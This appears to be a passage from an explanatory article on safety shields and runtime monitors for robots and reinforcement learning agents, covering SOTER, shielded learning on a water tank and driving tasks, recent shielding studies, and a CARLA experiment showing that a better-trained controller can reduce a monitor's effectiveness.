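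Earlier systems of this type had no principled way to switch back from the safe controller to the advanced one. In SOTER, engineers define a smaller "safer" region inside the safe region. The safe controller must keep the robot in the safe region and bring it into the safer one, where the decision module returns control to the advanced controller.

The gap between the two boundaries prevents rapid switching. Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 metre from a wall, flies at up to 4 m/s and needs 2 metres to stop. The decision module checks its position every 0.5 seconds, during which the drone can cover another 2 metres. The module therefore has to switch to the safe controller when the wall is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 metres away. If it returned control to the advanced controller at 5.1 metres, that controller could force another switch at the next check. If it waits until the drone is 8 metres away,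 the drone needs at least 0.75 seconds to get back to the 5-metre boundary.

The team built a surveillance drone with separate modules for planning a route, following it and landing before the battery runs out. In one experiment, a manufacturer's standard controller had to fly between four points. It optimised for time, and at high speed it overshot its turns and hit obstacles. But it flew safely for most of the mission, so abandoning it would have greatly reduced performance. The team reports that SOTER kept the drone safe when they deliberately introduced faults into the advanced controller. In the case study, they assumed fixed, known obstacles, no wind and trustworthy position estimates.

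SOTER's return rule would move a robot away from the edge of a prohibited zone, whereas SMOF's full stop leaves it there until an operator comes. However, the rule requires a second controller that can drive or fly the machine, and engineers must certify that controller. The rule also does not guarantee progress, because the advanced controller may steer towards the same obstacle as soon as it regains control.

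### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Without a safeguard, it has to crash to learn that crashing is bad. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use a shield to prevent crashes during and after training.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. Each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

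The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. In three seconds the level could rise by 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 could fill the tank to 100. It lets the agent close the valve only when the tank contains at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres could flow out before the valve may open again. Within these limits, the agent can learn which water levels use the least energy.

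The team describes two places for the shield:

| | Before the agent chooses | After the agent has chosen |
|---|---|---|
| What the shield does | Gives the agent a list of safe actions | Replaces the chosen action if it is unsafe |
| Advantage | The agent learns only from actions it could really take | The shield also works with a finished controller that was not designed for it |
| Drawback | The agent must be able to choose from a changing list | The designers must decide what the agent learns from a rejected action |

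A shield that replaces actions can interfere less if the agent gives it a ranked list of several actions. The shield then takes the first safe action on the list and chooses one itself only if none of them is safe.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designers can either penalise the agent for the action it chose or give that action the reward earned by its replacement. The second method gives the agent no reason to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. A penalty discourages unsafe actions, but the agent may still choose them. With either method, the shield has to stay on after training.

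The experiments were small simulations. An agent learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the video game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation without changing the score. On one of two grids, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the shortest route, so how a shield corrects an agent can affect what it learns.

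Adding the shield only after training can reduce performance more than training the agent with it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared the two approaches on tasks such as cruise control and an oil pump. An agent trained with the shield learns a near-optimal strategy within the shield's limits, whereas one trained without it may learn an unsafe strategy that the shield then keeps correcting.

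### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies apply shields to larger problems and to cases where nobody has an exact model.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) shields "options", which are short sequences of actions. Its agent must cross a large map while avoiding a military zone and, during school hours, the streets around a school. A learned component, the critic, estimates how likely each option is to end in a violation. *ShieldVLA* (2026) applies shielding to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the shield learns a statistical model of how the system moves and can use a backup controller.

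*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that learn only from recorded data. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a software tool and tests it on grids with lava or a pursuing adversary.

| Setting | Compared with | Safety violations | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large map, shielded options | The two other methods that reliably solved the task | 87% and 83% fewer in total; almost none if the critic was trained beforehand | Quickly learned an optimal policy |
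| Vision-language-action models | An unconstrained model and one trained with safety penalties | Lowest collision rate in nearly all environments | Highest success rate in nearly all environments |
| Learned motion model with backup controller | Other methods that strictly enforced safety | Some early in training, none at the end | Highest average reward in 7 of 10 cases |
| Learning from recorded data | The same methods without a shield | Counted through negative rewards | Better average and worst-case results with small datasets, similar results with large ones |
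| Grid with a pursuing adversary | The same agent without a shield | Agent persistently avoided the adversary; without a shield, it kept getting caught | Quickly learned to reach the goal; without a shield, reward stayed low |

Violations and task performance have to be considered together. On the large map, several other methods also had few violations, but their agents never learned to solve the task. On the lava grid, by contrast, the unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

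The success rate for vision-language-action models includes only runs that reach the goal without any violation. A safer robot therefore scores higher even if it reaches the goal no more often than before, so the success rate does not measure how much a shield reduces task performance.

These results suggest that a shield often helps an agent learn, because the agent wastes less time on disasters. The evidence for strict safety is weaker, because several of the shields rely on learned estimates or accept a small probability of violation, so they lack the guarantee that Bloem and colleagues prove for the traffic light.

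### If the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable, because identifying unsafe actions requires some information about their effects. The model can be coarse, though. For the water tank, the engineers need to know only the ranges of the flows, not the heater's energy consumption.

A coarse model makes the shield stricter. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 5 litres per second, the shield would have to keep the valve closed above 84 litres instead of 93. The shield's interference is therefore minimal only for the model it uses, and better measurements can reduce it.

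An incorrect model is more dangerous than a coarse one. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can make the tank overflow. When the system does something that the model excludes, the shield wins the synthesis game and no longer has to prevent anything.

One answer is to learn the model. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) infers an automaton from the system's behaviour while the agent is learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probabilities of a Markov decision process and updates the shield as the estimates improve. In most of its test environments, there were about as many violations with the learned shield as with a shield built from the true model. The agent's reward fell when the shield was first updated, after 1,000 episodes,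 and recovered as the agent adapted.

Learning a model from experience suits simulators and systems in which an accident does little harm. It is less suitable for a robot that works among people, because the early versions of the shield are inaccurate and the accidents they fail to prevent can injure someone.

### If the model is large

The traffic light shield took a fraction of a second to compute. Bloem and colleagues also tried to compute shields for increasingly large sets of properties for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. A set with 12 states took 0.1 seconds and one with 15 states took 65 seconds, but the computation did not finish within an hour for three sets with between 12 and 23 states. In the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the number of states in the properties, because the shield has to track every combination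 of possibilities after a violation.

The team replies that critical properties are usually few and simple. The number of states is also a poor guide to difficulty. Synthesising a shield took 33 seconds for a property with 259 states, which requires something to happen within 256 steps, but 377 seconds for a more complicated property with 18 states.

A shield for reinforcement learning doesn't need to track what the controller might have been meant to do, so its game is smaller. The water tank's game has 602 states. The game's size depends on the safety specification and the abstract model, and engineers can leave out anything that doesn't affect safety. This works well for a tank with one valve but is less convincing for a robot in a crowd, where every person's position affects safety. Recovery-based shielding instead requires engineers to find a backup controller and precompute a set of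 states within which that controller can keep the system safe.

### When a better controller makes the system less safe

Assessing the controller and the monitor separately assumes that the monitor prevents the same proportion of crashes whichever controller it is paired with. If the controller alone would crash 0.5 times per kilometre and the monitor prevents 76 per cent of crashes, the vehicle should crash 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 times per kilometre. Under this assumption, reducing the controller's crash rate would reduce the vehicle's crash rate by the same proportion.

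Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this reasoning in CARLA, a driving simulator. They saved a neural network controller at five stages of its training and drove each version through 2,400 scenarios. They then replayed the runs for all five versions with the same monitor, which detected obstacles by LiDAR and triggered emergency braking.

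| Traffic | Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Crashes prevented by the monitor | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The stage 5 controller was clearly safer than the stage 2 controller when each ran alone, but less safe when each ran with the monitor. In dense traffic, it caused 26 per cent fewer crashes than the stage 2 controller without the monitor and 18 per cent more with it. The stage 5 controller had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor could handle, and those that remained were more often too difficult for the monitor. Someone who assumed that the monitor was still as effective as at stage 2 would have underestimated the average crash rate at stage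 5 by 39 per cent.

Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that such reversals are common. Their car was barely trained and crashed far more often than any real product would. The monitor could act only in the last two seconds before a crash, so its false alarms could not cause accidents. It reduced the crash rate at every stage. The experiment does show that people writing a safety case cannot assume the monitor will stay as effective when the controller changes.

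A proof for a shield or a SMOF strategy covers every controller, as long as the model is right and the sensors and actuators work. A controller can therefore reduce the monitor's effectiveness only in cases the proof leaves out, such as when a sensor misses an obstacle. A new controller may get into these cases more or less often than the old one.

Shielded training could make this worse. In the study of recovery-based shielding, the agent's own policy was still unsafe after training, and only the shield prevented violations. Such an agent depends completely on its shield for safety, so a sensor fault that disables the shield would be more dangerous than with an agent that had learned to avoid unsafe actions. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to reassess the controller and monitor together each time the controller is retrained, which takes far more work than testing each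 part once.
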